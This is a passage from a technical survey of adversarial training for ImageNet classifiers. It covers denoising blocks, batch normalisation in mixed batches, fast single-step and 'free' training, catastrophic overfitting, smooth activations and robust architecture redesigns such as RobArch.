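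Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, trained a ResNet-152 with and without denoising blocks at 4/255, the radius that has since become standard, using 30 attack steps. Under a strong untargeted attack, the plain network kept 39.7% accuracy and the denoising network 38.9%. They used only 1,000 test images, so the difference is eight images, which is too small to be meaningful. Their networks also used a smooth activation function instead of ReLU, which may have changed what the blocks could contribute. Even so, this is the most direct evidence on the blocks at 4/255, and it shows no benefit.

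Qin and colleagues also ran untargeted attacks on the published 16/255 networks. Accuracy fell to 6.3% for the plain network and 7.5% for the denoising one, far below their accuracy under targeted attack. Many of the attacked images seemed to them to have parts of other objects superimposed, and they suspected that 16/255 was too large a radius for ImageNet.

### The CAAD 2018 contest

The Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD) continued the 2017 NIPS contest with a much harsher scoring rule. A defence scored on an image only if it correctly classified every attacker's version of that image. The attacks were black-box, with a perturbation radius of 32/255, twice the radius used in training.

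Xie and colleagues first ran a trial against the five strongest attacks from 2017. Under the new rule, the defence that had won that year scored 0.04%, mostly because of two attacks. A plain ResNet-152 from the new training runs scored 43.1%. Adding null blocks raised this to 44.1%, and the mean, median and bilateral filters did no better. Only non-local blocks, which average over the whole image, gave a convincing gain against these transferred attacks, reaching 46.4% with four blocks and 49.5% with one after every residual block.

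The contest entry was a ResNeXt-101, a relative of ResNet with parallel paths inside each block, with non-local filters throughout. GeekPwn (2018), the hacking event that hosted the contest, announced the results in Shanghai on 24 October. The entry came first with 50.6% accuracy against transferred attacks from 48 unknown attackers. The runner-up scored 40.8%, and every other team scored below 10%. In the white-box test, however, the entry was less robust than the ResNet-152 with four blocks, keeping 40.4% accuracy under 100 attack steps compared with 45.5%.

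### Clean images in the batch

Xie and Yuille used the same training code to find out which parts of the recipe mattered. The largest effect came from training on adversarial images alone instead of mixing in clean ones, which raised a ResNet-152's robust accuracy by 18.3 points. They also tried intermediate mixtures, keeping all the adversarial images and removing the clean ones a fifth at a time.

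| Clean images kept | Clean accuracy | 10 attack steps | 2,000 attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 78.0% | 56.2% | 20.9% |
| 80% | 77.4% | 56.8% | 20.3% |
| 60% | 75.5% | 54.6% | 15.3% |
| 40% | 73.9% | 54.1% | 29.1% |
| 20% | 68.0% | 54.6% | 32.1% |
| None | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |

The mixed recipes did better than purely adversarial training on both clean images and images attacked for ten steps, but they were less robust to the longer attack. Removing clean images from training did not steadily improve robustness, and the network trained on 60% of them was the least robust.

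Xie and Yuille blamed batch normalisation, and called their explanation the two-domain hypothesis: clean and adversarial images come from different distributions. The layer transforms each activation *x* as follows:

$$\hat{x}=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

The mean μ and standard deviation σ are computed from the current batch during training and are running averages at test time. The scale γ and offset β are learned. If a channel averages 0 on clean images and 2 on adversarial ones, a batch with equal numbers of each has a mean of 1, which is wrong for both.

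The results with separate statistics fitted the hypothesis. The network used two sets of batch normalisation layers, one for clean images and one for adversarial images, and shared all the convolutional filters. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019) had introduced this method to raise accuracy on clean images. With the adversarial set switched on, the network was almost as robust as after training on adversarial images alone. With the clean set switched on, it reached 79.3% accuracy on clean images, slightly more than an ordinarily trained ResNet-152. The results with group normalisation, which computes its statistics within each image and so avoids mixing the two kinds, also fitted the hypothesis. That network reached 39.0% accuracy under attack and 67.5% on clean images.

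Ordinary filters could not replace adversarially trained ones. When Xie and Yuille retrained only the normalisation layers of an adversarially trained network on clean images, its clean accuracy rose from 62.3% to 73%. When they retrained only the normalisation layers of an ordinary network on adversarial images, its accuracy under attack was 0%.

### Two domains or two tasks

Two sets of normalisation layers duplicate both the statistics μ and σ and the learned scales γ and offsets β. Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, separated the two effects on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 at 4/255. When clean and adversarial images shared everything, robust accuracy fell almost to zero by the end of training. It stayed above 34% with two full sets of layers, but also with shared statistics and separate scales and offsets, so separate statistics were unnecessary.

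Rebuffi and colleagues found that group normalisation also failed unless it had separate scales and offsets, whereas Xie and Yuille had found that it worked. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the difference to their untargeted attack, which is stronger than a targeted one. Their result also weakens the earlier suggestion that mixed batches do little harm at small radii, since under untargeted attack they are a severe problem even at 4/255.

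Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, tested every combination on CIFAR-10 with a small ResNet. They trained every network on mixed batches. For networks with two modes, the table gives accuracy in the robust mode.

| Separate for clean and adversarial images | 10-step PGD, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
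| Nothing | 49.8% | 7.0% | 0.5% |
| Statistics only | 49.4% | 43.0% | 10.6% |
| Scale and offset only | 51.0% | 44.6% | 23.4% |
| Both | 51.3% | 46.2% | 23.1% |

Separate statistics help at the smaller radius, so the original explanation was partly right, but the learned parameters matter more. Ten-step PGD hardly distinguishes the four networks (first column), which is another reason not to rely on short attacks.

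Zhang and colleagues also found a flaw in a plot that Xie and Yuille had offered as evidence. The plot showed very different statistics inside the network for clean and adversarial images, but each set came from a network with its own scales and offsets. When Zhang and colleagues used the same scales and offsets for both kinds of image, the statistics nearly coincided. In an ordinarily trained network, random noise of the same size shifted the statistics about as much as an attack did.

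They proposed that the conflict is between two tasks, high clean accuracy and robustness, and that the network needs a few separate parameters for each. Another remedy is to bring the two tasks closer by penalising the difference between the network's outputs for a clean image and its perturbed copy. This raised AutoAttack accuracy at 16/255 from 0.5% to 23.6% with a single set of normalisation layers. The penalty resembles logit pairing, which had helped much less in Xie and Yuille's ImageNet runs.

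Having two sets of layers also makes it hard to choose between them at test time, because nobody can tell whether an image has been attacked. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) uses both sets in training but classifies every test image with the adversarial set. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, removed the layers altogether. Their ResNet-50, trained on mixed batches at 8/255, reached 74.1% on clean images and 23.6% under PGD, compared with 59.3% and 13.6% with batch normalisation. According to Rebuffi and colleagues, its robustness suffers under stronger attacks. The simplest solution is still to leave clean images out of the batch, but this lowers clean accuracy.

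### Deeper networks

Batch normalisation caused problems even when training used no clean images. In some channels, the batch variance had not settled near its running average by the end of training, so the layers behaved differently in training and at test time. Xie and Yuille switched to the running averages for the last ten epochs, which required no extra computation and raised a plain ResNet-152's accuracy under a 2,000-step attack from 39.2% to 42.2%. They kept this change when they made the network deeper. The table compares their results with those of the denoising network, all for targeted attacks at 16/255.

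| Network | Clean accuracy | 10 steps | 100 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 62.3% | 52.5% | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| ResNet-152, four denoising blocks | 65.3% | 55.7% | 45.5% | 42.6% |
| ResNet-152, running averages | 62.1% | 52.4% | 43.9% | 42.2% |
| Same, batches of 2,048 | 62.7% | 53.3% | 45.0% | 43.3% |
| ResNet-200, running averages | 63.5% | 53.8% | 45.1% | 43.8% |
| ResNet-338, running averages | 65.4% | 55.5% | 46.6% | 44.6% |
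| ResNet-518, running averages | 66.7% | 56.7% | 48.1% | 46.2% |
| ResNet-638, running averages | 67.2% | 57.2% | 48.7% | 46.7% |

Under the longest attack, a plain ResNet-152 with improved normalisation and a smaller batch does slightly better than the one with denoising blocks, so these two changes to the training procedure helped as much as the new architecture. The network with denoising blocks is still better on clean images and under a ten-step attack. It might also have benefited from the same training changes, but Xie and Yuille did not test this.

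Increasing depth helped more. Going from 152 to 338 layers added 2.4 points of robust accuracy, while the same change added only 0.5 points of clean accuracy in ordinary training. Robust accuracy was still rising at 638 layers. Xie and Yuille concluded that networks that seem deep enough for clean images still underfit adversarial ones. However, a ResNet-638 needs roughly four times the computation of a ResNet-152 for each of the 31 passes per image, and its robust accuracy is only 4.5 points higher.

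### What later recipes kept

XCiT, Swin and ConvNeXt, which came to lead on ImageNet, have no denoising blocks. The ViT-B/16 that Rebuffi and colleagues trained at 4/255 also has none, and it kept about 50% accuracy under a 40-step untargeted attack. Self-attention in every block of a ViT computes nearly the same weighted average as the denoising filter, but designers put it there for general recognition, and the evidence from Qin and colleagues gives little reason to add more of it for robustness.

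Later recipes kept large networks, although they added capacity in ways other than stacking hundreds of extra layers. They also kept multi-step attacks, but with far fewer steps. On CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues found that networks trained with one or two steps at 8/255 had 0% accuracy under their strongest attack, while four steps gave 45.9% and sixteen gave 46.1%. Two steps can be enough at ImageNet's smaller radius. Rebuffi and colleagues trained their ViT-B/16 with two, whereas the single-step methods they tried produced no robustness.

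Qin and colleagues also made two-step training more effective on ImageNet by penalizing any difference between the loss near an image and a linear prediction from the gradient at that image. The penalty discourages the sharp curvature that causes gradient masking. Their ResNet-152 kept 47.0% accuracy at 4/255 after 7 hours of training, compared with 39.7% after 36 hours of 30-step PGD training. Both runs used 128 TPU cores.

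## Cheaper training for ResNet-50

Few university groups could train on 128 processors. Between April 2019 and January 2020, two teams reduced the hardware needed for ImageNet adversarial training to a single machine with four graphics cards. Shafahi and colleagues trained a robust ResNet-50 in about two days, and Wong and colleagues did it in twelve hours, though both gave up some accuracy for the speed.

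### Replaying each batch

PGD training runs separate backward passes for the pixels and for the weights. Yet a backward pass for the weights already works from the loss back to the first layer, and continuing to the pixels costs very little more. The "free" training of Shafahi and colleagues takes both gradients from the same pass and applies them together:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\tau\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

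$$\delta\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\left(\delta+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right)\right)$$

Here τ is the learning rate, and both gradients use the weights from before the update. One pass gives the attack only one step, so the trainer repeats each batch *m* times. To keep total compute the same as in ordinary training, Shafahi and colleagues divide the number of epochs by *m*. With *m* = 4, a 92-epoch run goes through ImageNet 23 times. Each new batch starts with the perturbation left over from the previous one, even though the images are different.

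At a radius of 2/255, a ResNet-50 trained with four replays reached 64.4% accuracy on clean images and 43.4% under a 100-step attack, compared with 76.0% and 0.04% for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50. Two replays gave 71.2% and 36.3%. Eight gave 58.1% and 40.0%, both lower than with four, probably because the network made fewer passes through the data.

The method is still in use. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) relies on it for its robust networks, and *SORA* includes it as a baseline.

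### A single step from a random start

Wong and colleagues asked why free training worked when FGSM training had failed. Both take steps of the full radius, but FGSM starts from the clean image and free training starts from the previous batch's perturbation. That perturbation was made for different images and is a poor first guess, so they suspected that any non-zero start would work. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255, FGSM training from the clean image gave 0% accuracy under a 50-step attack. Starting from the previous perturbation gave 42.4%, and starting from a random point gave 44.0%.

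Their recipe draws a random starting value for every pixel, takes one step of 1.25 times the radius and clips the result:

$$\delta=\mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\left(\delta_0+1.25\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\delta_0,y)\right)\right),\qquad \delta_0\sim\mathrm{Uniform}(-\varepsilon,\varepsilon)$$

At a radius of 4/255, the step is 5/255. A pixel with value 120 and a positive gradient can rise to at most 124. If the random start puts it at 121, the step takes it to 126 and clipping returns it to 124. If it starts at 117, it ends at 122. On average, five pixels in eight end at the limit and the rest end short of it. Plain FGSM moves practically every pixel to the limit, and Wong and colleagues think that networks trained this way learn to resist only such extreme perturbations. In support of this, a step of twice the radius, which also always ends at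 the limit, brought robust accuracy back to 0%.

Tramèr and colleagues had followed their random start with a step of the same size, so every pixel ended either at the perturbation limit or back at its original value. In ten MNIST runs, Wong and colleagues found that this version averaged 34.6% robust accuracy, with a standard deviation of 36 points. Their own version averaged 86.2%, with a standard deviation below one point.

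Gradient masking had been found so often that a good score under PGD was weak evidence that a network trained on single steps was robust. Wong and colleagues therefore also used an exact solver on very small MNIST networks to check whether any allowed perturbation could change the prediction. At a radius of 0.1, the solver proved that none could for 96.8% of images with single-step training and 96.7% with PGD training.

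The rest of the speedup came from techniques from DAWNBench, a contest for fast non-adversarial training. The learning rate rises linearly from zero to a maximum and then falls, which lets the network converge in far fewer epochs. Much of the arithmetic uses 16-bit numbers (half precision). Image size also increases during training, with six epochs at 160 pixels, six at 352 and three at full size. These phases took 2.0, 5.3 and 4.8 hours on four RTX 2080 Ti cards.

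Fifteen epochs with one attack step amount to 30 training passes, a third of a standard 90-epoch run. Half precision saved only 2.5 of 14.6 hours, so the short schedule matters much more. With the same techniques and computation, free training reached 27.8% accuracy under PGD at 4/255, compared with 30.2% for the single-step recipe, though Wong and colleagues had not tuned free training for the shorter schedule.

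### Catastrophic overfitting

In single-step training, a model can suddenly lose its robustness to multi-step attacks, even on the training images. Wong and colleagues coined the term catastrophic overfitting for this failure. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) distinguishes it from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy declines gradually.

Robust accuracy can collapse without any sign in the training loss, but a test that takes little compute can detect it. At the end of each epoch, the trainer runs a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images and stops if accuracy under the attack has collapsed. On CIFAR-10, FGSM training without a random start reached 38.9% robust accuracy when stopped in time. Its clean accuracy was 71.1%, compared with 85.2% for the full run.

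*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) tracked a collapse on CIFAR-10 almost batch by batch. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, and the steep part of the fall lasted only 75 batches. Clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% around the same time. The cosine similarity between the directions of the training attack and PGD fell from 0.82 to 0.00, after which the network was in effect training on clean images.

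The test attack must be strong enough to reveal the collapse. Afterwards, robust accuracy measured with a three-step attack (step size 2/255) rose to 86%, while a ten-step attack broke the network's defense. Pan proposes keeping a running average of the weights and resetting the network to it whenever accuracy under ten-step PGD drops. This prevented collapse in every run on three small datasets, but only when combined with extra loss terms. Under plain FGSM training, the averaged weights stayed robust through the collapse, but resetting the network to them did not solve the problem.

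Even with a random start, training can still collapse at larger radii. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, added a penalty that keeps the gradients around an image pointing the same way. This prevents collapse but makes training about three times slower than plain FGSM training. De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, prevented collapse with less computation by using stronger starting noise and not clipping afterwards. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, reported that images with large gradients are the most likely to set off a collapse, and gave those images smaller steps. Their method raised robust accuracy on both ImageNet and CIFAR.

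Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 at 4/255 without collapse. But Rebuffi and colleagues got no robustness from single-step training of a ViT-B/16 at the same radius, so a small radius alone does not make single-step training safe.

### Penalising curvature

The penalty that Qin and colleagues added to two-step training targets the curvature behind such failures. It is based on how far the loss departs from a straight-line prediction anywhere within the radius:

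$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\left|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\delta^{T}\nabla_x L(x)\right|$$

Suppose the loss on a photograph is 0.5 and the gradient predicts that a certain perturbation will add 0.3. If the loss on the perturbed photograph is in fact 2.0, the gap is 1.2. By the triangle inequality, no perturbation can raise the loss by more than the predicted change plus the largest gap:

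$$L(x+\delta)\le L(x)+\left|\delta^{T}\nabla_x L(x)\right|+\gamma(\varepsilon,x)$$

The local linearity regulariser penalises both terms. With δ* as the perturbation that produces the largest gap, the network minimises

$$L(x)+\lambda\,\gamma(\varepsilon,x)+\mu\left|\delta^{*T}\nabla_x L(x)\right|$$

For ImageNet at 4/255, Qin and colleagues set λ to 3, μ to 6, and the weight of the clean loss to 3. They searched for δ* in two steps and raised the radius from zero to its full size over the first 20 epochs.

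Ordinary two-step training had left no robustness on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but adding the linearity penalty alone raised accuracy under the strongest attack to 44.5%. With the penalty and only one step, accuracy was 1.6%. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports the same link between robustness and linearity on ImageNet, where a similar measure of the gap was about a hundred times smaller in robust networks than in an ordinary one.

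On ImageNet, removing the last term of the objective, which penalises the size of the predicted change, lowered the ResNet-152's robust accuracy from 47.0% to 41.3%, not far above the 39.7% from 30-step PGD training. Most of the gain over PGD training therefore came from this penalty, and much less from linearity. The full regulariser's lead over PGD training is 73 images out of 1,000, too large to be chance. A stronger attack that tries every wrong class would have taken days on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, that attack lowered accuracy by about two points for the regularised networks and more than five for the PGD-trained ones, which suggests that it would not have erased the lead on ImageNet.

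### The reference ResNets and the price of speed

The table compares the faster recipes with slower training by the same teams, all at 4/255. Each team measured robust accuracy with its own untargeted gradient attack, so comparisons within a team are the most reliable.

| Team and training | Network | Hardware | Hours | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi: free, four replays | ResNet-50 | 4 P100 | 50 | 60.2% | 31.8% |
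| Shafahi: free, four replays | ResNet-152 | 4 P100 | about 120 | 64.4% | 36.0% |
| Shafahi: two-step PGD | ResNet-50 | 4 P100 | 174 | 64.1% | 36.3% |
| Wong: single step | ResNet-50 | 4 RTX 2080 Ti | 12 | 55.5% | 30.2% |
| Wong: free, four replays | ResNet-50 | 4 RTX 2080 Ti | 52 | 60.4% | 31.1% |
| Qin: local linearity, two steps | ResNet-152 | 128 TPU cores | 7 | 72.7% | 47.0% |
| Qin: 30-step PGD | ResNet-152 | 128 TPU cores | 36 | 69.2% | 39.7% |

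Free training lowered robust accuracy by 4.5 points and clean accuracy by 3.9 points compared with two-step PGD. A larger free-trained network, ResNet-152, matched the two-step ResNet-50 in about two thirds of the training time, although it is slower at inference. The single-step recipe lost about one more point of robust accuracy than free training and five more points of clean accuracy. Local linearity was the only one of the three methods to improve both accuracies, but it still needed a cluster.

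The networks that later work most often uses for comparison come from *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, for which Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained dozens of networks with one plain recipe and released them all. The paper tests whether robust networks learn features that are more useful for other tasks, and finds that they often do. A simple classifier on top of a frozen ResNet-50 reached 93.4% on CIFAR-10 when the network had been adversarially trained at 4/255, and 78.2% when it had been trained on clean images.

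The recipe trains from random weights for 90 epochs, using PGD-3 with steps of two thirds of the radius. The batch size is 512, and the learning rate starts at 0.1 and drops tenfold every 30 epochs. Each epoch takes four passes over the data, three for the attack and one for the weight update, so the full run takes 360 passes, twelve times as many as the single-step run. At the speed Wong and colleagues measured for free training in single precision, a ResNet-50 would need about 200 hours on their machine.

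At 4/255, Salman and colleagues report clean accuracies of 63.9% for the ResNet-50 and 68.4% for the Wide-ResNet-50-2, compared with 75.8% and 77.0% after ordinary training. RobustBench lists their robust accuracies under AutoAttack as about 35% and 38%. The single-step ResNet-50 has about 26%, four points lower than in its developers' PGD test. This is near the bottom of the leaderboard, on which *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 30 ImageNet models with robust accuracies from 26% to 64%.

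The twelve-hour recipe scored about nine points lower than the reference ResNet-50 in robust accuracy and eight points lower in clean accuracy. The weaker attack is not the only cause, since the run also used a sixth as many epochs. Using the same fast techniques on CIFAR-10, Wong and colleagues reached 50.7% robust accuracy with seven-step PGD and 46.1% with a single step, although they described single-step training as effective as PGD. Web-scale training later used weak attacks for most of the run, followed by a short phase with stronger ones.

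## Smooth activations and redesigned residual networks

The recipes described so far mostly changed the training procedure. From 2020, two lines of work changed the network itself. One replaced the ReLU activation with a smooth function, and the other rebuilt ResNet-50 piece by piece. Each gained about nine points of robust accuracy over a plain ResNet-50. However, training a ReLU network against a stronger attack can achieve much of the gain from smooth activations.

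### The kink in ReLU

The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so a unit that passes back no gradient at an input of −0.01 passes back all of it at 0.01.

Adversarial training uses gradients both to perturb the pixels and to update the weights, and the jump in ReLU's derivative at zero can make both gradients less reliable. A single-step attack pushes many units across zero, but the gradient at the starting point doesn't reflect those crossings. The weight update has a similar problem, because a slightly different perturbation would have switched some units on and others off, changing the gradient.

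A group that included two of the researchers behind the denoising networks proposed smooth adversarial training in 2020. It leaves the training procedure as it is and replaces ReLU with a function whose slope changes gradually. One such function is the sigmoid linear unit, or SiLU:

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(x)=\frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}$$

SiLU's slope is 0.495 at −0.01 and 0.505 at 0.01, so the gradient hardly changes when a unit's input crosses zero. Far from zero, SiLU and ReLU are almost the same. The survey *Adversarial Training* also lists Softplus, GELU and ELU among the replacements for ReLU. Softplus is ln(1 + *e<sup>x</sup>*), GELU multiplies *x* by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*, and ELU keeps positive inputs but turns negative ones into *e<sup>x</sup>* − 1.

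To separate the two effects, the group kept ReLU in the forward pass and used the derivative of a smooth function in the backward pass, first only for the attack and then only for the weight update. Each change alone raised robust accuracy, and combining them raised it further.

### What smoothness adds to a ResNet-50

A ResNet-50 trained on a single-step attack reached 42.3% robust accuracy with SiLU throughout the network, compared with 33.0% with ReLU. SiLU also raised clean accuracy by 0.9 points without adding computation to training. The robust accuracies come from a 200-step PGD attack at 4/255, not from AutoAttack.

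In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) later made a similar comparison with GELU and included AutoAttack in the evaluation. They trained both networks for 100 epochs with one attack step at 4/255.

| Activation in ResNet-50 | Clean | 5-step PGD | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 66.8% | 38.7% | 32.3% | 26.4% |
| GELU | 67.4% | 44.0% | 40.3% | 35.5% |

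GELU's advantage over ReLU holds under AutoAttack and grows from 5.3 to 9.1 points as the attack gets stronger. Weak attacks overestimated the robustness of the ReLU network more than that of the GELU network, which suggests that single-step training had left the ReLU network's loss more sharply curved.

A stronger training attack also helps a ReLU network. The reference ResNet-50 of Salman and colleagues uses ReLU and three attack steps, and its AutoAttack accuracy is 35.0%, almost the same as that of the GELU network trained with one step. The comparison is rough because the ReLU network's clean accuracy is 3.5 points lower and the two schedules differ somewhat. Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, retrained the GELU network with two attack steps. Both versions scored 36.7% on the same 1,000 images, so GELU seems to have made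 one attack step sufficient.

This fits with a finding, cited in *Adversarial Training*, that SiLU reduces catastrophic overfitting. The same work found that Leaky ReLU also helps. Leaky ReLU still has a kink, but its slope for negative inputs is small instead of zero. Smoothness may therefore not be the whole explanation, and part of the trouble with ReLU may be that it blocks the gradient for negative inputs.

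### EfficientNet-L1

The 2020 group also applied smooth activations to EfficientNet, a family of convolutional networks from Google that grow in depth, width and input size together. EfficientNet-L1 reached 82.2% accuracy on clean images and 58.6% under PGD. It beat the previous best, the ResNet-152 that Qin and colleagues trained with local linearity, by 9.5 points on clean images and 11.6 under PGD.

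Most of this gain came from the larger network. Replacing ReLU with SiLU added 9.3 points to a ResNet-50, and replacing that ResNet-50 with EfficientNet-L1 added another 16.3.

EfficientNet-L1's 58.6% is hard to compare with later records, because those use AutoAttack. *RobArch* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) claimed the top AutoAttack score on the ImageNet leaderboard with 48.9%, so EfficientNet-L1 can't have had a comparable score there at the time. AutoAttack accuracy was two points lower than 100-step PGD accuracy for the best RobArch network, and nearly five points lower for Bai's GELU network. If EfficientNet-L1 lost a similar amount, it would score between 54% and 57%, but this is only a guess.

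### Rebuilding ResNet-50

Changing a network often makes it bigger, and bigger networks tend to be more robust, so Peng and colleagues kept the parameter count near ResNet-50's 26 million in most of their tests. They trained more than 150 networks on ImageNet with the twelve-hour single-step recipe of Wong and colleagues, and measured robust accuracy with ten-step PGD at 4/255. A few months later, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) condensed the results into three design rules in *Robust Principles* and repeated the main runs with different random seeds.

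The table shows the effect of each change on a ResNet-50 by itself and the cumulative effect of the changes from top to bottom. The standard deviation of robust accuracy across repeated runs was about 0.3 points or less, so every step is larger than the noise.

| Change | Clean, alone | Robust, alone | Clean, cumulative | Robust, cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1% | 30.6% | 56.1% | 30.6% |
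| More blocks, narrower stages | 57.4% | 33.3% | 57.9% | 33.9% |
| Gentler stem | 57.1% | 33.1% | 58.0% | 34.9% |
| Squeeze-and-excitation | 57.8% | 32.6% | 60.2% | 36.4% |
| SiLU for ReLU | 58.2% | 34.1% | 62.0% | 39.7% |

(In the "alone" columns, the first change moves blocks between stages without narrowing them.)

**Depth and width.** The rule for the shape of the network uses the ratio of width to depth, averaged over all stages except the last:

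$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{W_i}{D_i}$$

Here *n* is the number of stages, *W<sub>i</sub>* the number of channels in the 3×3 convolutions of stage *i*, and *D<sub>i</sub>* the number of blocks. ResNet-50 has 3, 4 and 6 blocks in its first three stages and 64, 128 and 256 channels, which gives a ratio of 32. Among randomly sampled networks, those with ratios between 7.5 and 13.5 performed best. The redesigned network has 5, 8 and 13 blocks in those stages and a ratio of about 9.

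Its last stage has one block instead of three. Blocks there hold far more parameters than earlier ones, so removing two keeps the total parameter count about the same even though the network gains eleven blocks overall. Computation still increases, because a ResNet block needs about the same amount in every stage, as the grid shrinks while the channels multiply. Going from 16 blocks to 27 at the original widths adds roughly two thirds to the computation, which may explain some of the benefit.

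Adding depth helps only up to a point, at least with single-step training. A version with 54 blocks and correspondingly fewer channels had a clean accuracy of 61.4%, but its robust accuracy fell to 27.2%, and to 5.7% at a radius of 8/255. Peng and colleagues attribute the drop to catastrophic overfitting.

ResNet-50's stem, the layers before the first block, halves the image's resolution twice, once with a convolution and once with max pooling. Postponing the second halving until the first block raised robust accuracy by about 2.5 points. A stem that splits the image into non-overlapping 4-by-4 patches did less well, at 31.7%. When Peng and colleagues made the patches overlap by reducing the stride to three, two and then one pixel, robust accuracy rose to 32.4%, 32.8% and 33.2%. Widening the stem from 64 to 96 channels raised robust accuracy by about 1.5 points and added almost no parameters.

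Squeeze-and-excitation is a small add-on that averages each channel over the whole image, feeds the averages through a tiny network, and uses the output to scale each channel up or down. The reduction ratio *r* sets how much the tiny network compresses the averages. Earlier work had found that the add-on harmed robustness on CIFAR-10 with *r* = 16. Peng and colleagues, who used *r* = 4 on ImageNet, attribute their different result to *r*. In their own sweep, though, the add-on did worse than no add-on only when *r* was above 32, so *r* can't fully explain the difference.

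RegNetX and RegNetY, two closely related families of existing networks, offer some further support for squeeze-and-excitation, which only RegNetY includes. With about 40 million parameters and the same low-compute training, RegNetX reached 36.9% robust accuracy and RegNetY reached 40.2%.

SiLU was the most effective single change that kept the network the same size. GELU gave a robust accuracy of 33.1%, and a version of SiLU with learned parameters gave 33.8%, slightly less than plain SiLU. Removing the first of the three batch normalisation layers in each block added 1.2 points when it was the only change, but only 0.4 to the nearly finished network. Instance normalisation, which normalises each channel of each image separately, performed very poorly, with a robust accuracy of 8.5%.

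Changes that helped individually did not always work well together. Replacing ReLU with SiLU helped in the squeeze-and-excitation module and helped more in the main blocks, but using SiLU in both places scored 1.2 points lower than using it only in the main blocks. Similarly, three width settings that each improved ResNet-50 performed worse together than the best one alone.

### The limits of a cheap test

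Single-step training made it possible to try so many networks, but it can collapse for reasons that have little to do with how robust a design could be. When Peng and colleagues shrank the stem's filter from 7×7 to 5×5, clean accuracy rose to 59.6% and robust accuracy fell to 0.1%. We can infer very little from this result about how robust a network with 5×5 filters would be if it were trained with a better attack.

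ConvNeXt-T reached only 10.5% in the same test and Swin-T 18.5%. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the optimiser and learning rate, which suit ResNets but not transformer-style networks. Croce and Hein reached 46.2% with ConvNeXt-T by using two attack steps, a suitable optimiser and a network already trained on clean images. The low-compute recipe is therefore reasonable for comparing relatives of ResNet-50 with each other, but poor for comparing them with other architectures.

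Peng and colleagues ran a small check of the ranking on three related networks: ResNet-50, the finished design and one intermediate version. The order stayed the same when they trained these networks with the full recipe of Salman and colleagues. Replacing ReLU with SiLU and dropping the one normalisation layer added 2.7 points of accuracy under AutoAttack. This is probably a better estimate of the gain from a smooth activation in multi-step training than the nine points from single-step experiments.

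### The finished networks

The final designs come in three sizes. To get from small to medium, Peng and colleagues added blocks in the same proportions, which worked better than widening the network or enlarging its filters. From medium to large, adding width helped more than adding depth. The table compares the three designs with ordinary residual networks, all trained with the full recipe.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | AutoAttack |
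|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 63.9% | 35.0% |
| RobArch-S | 26 million | 70.2% | 44.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 45 million | 67.1% | 39.8% |
| RobArch-M | 46 million | 71.9% | 46.3% |
| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 127 million | 69.3% | 42.0% |
| RobArch-L | 104 million | 73.4% | 48.9% |

*Robust Principles* repeats the accuracies of the three redesigned networks under the names Ra ResNet-50, Ra ResNet-101 and Ra WRN-101-2, so it is not a second measurement of the ImageNet gains. Peng and colleagues applied the same rules to several training methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the gains were mostly between one and three points.

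### A broad survey, mostly without adversarial training

*Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) compared 49 well-known architectures from 15 families, along with 1,200 networks sampled by automated search. All the well-known architectures were trained with the same data augmentation and 100-epoch limit. Robustness depended heavily on design. Under PGD at a radius of 0.5/255, Wide ResNet-101-2 scored 36.6%, while RepVGG-B3, another convolutional network with almost the same size and clean accuracy, scored 23.7%.

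In most families, larger networks were more robust. Small networks built for phones were an exception, and EfficientNets became less robust to l-infinity attacks as they grew. Tang and colleagues suspect that the larger input images are the cause, and larger inputs also went with lower robustness in the sampled networks. Adversarial training can still make a large EfficientNet very robust, as it did with EfficientNet-L1.

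The comparison of architectures used ordinary training, so it is of limited use for choosing a network for adversarial training. Bai and colleagues measured 0% robust accuracy for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 at 4/255, so such networks can only be ranked at much smaller radii, and the ranking can change with the radius. The vision transformer DeiT beat ResNeXt at 0.5/255 but lost to it at 2/255. The comparison also conflicts with the later redesign on at least one point. Tang and colleagues found that a deeper last stage improved robustness, while Peng and colleagues got better results by cutting it to a single block.

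### Design, size and training compared

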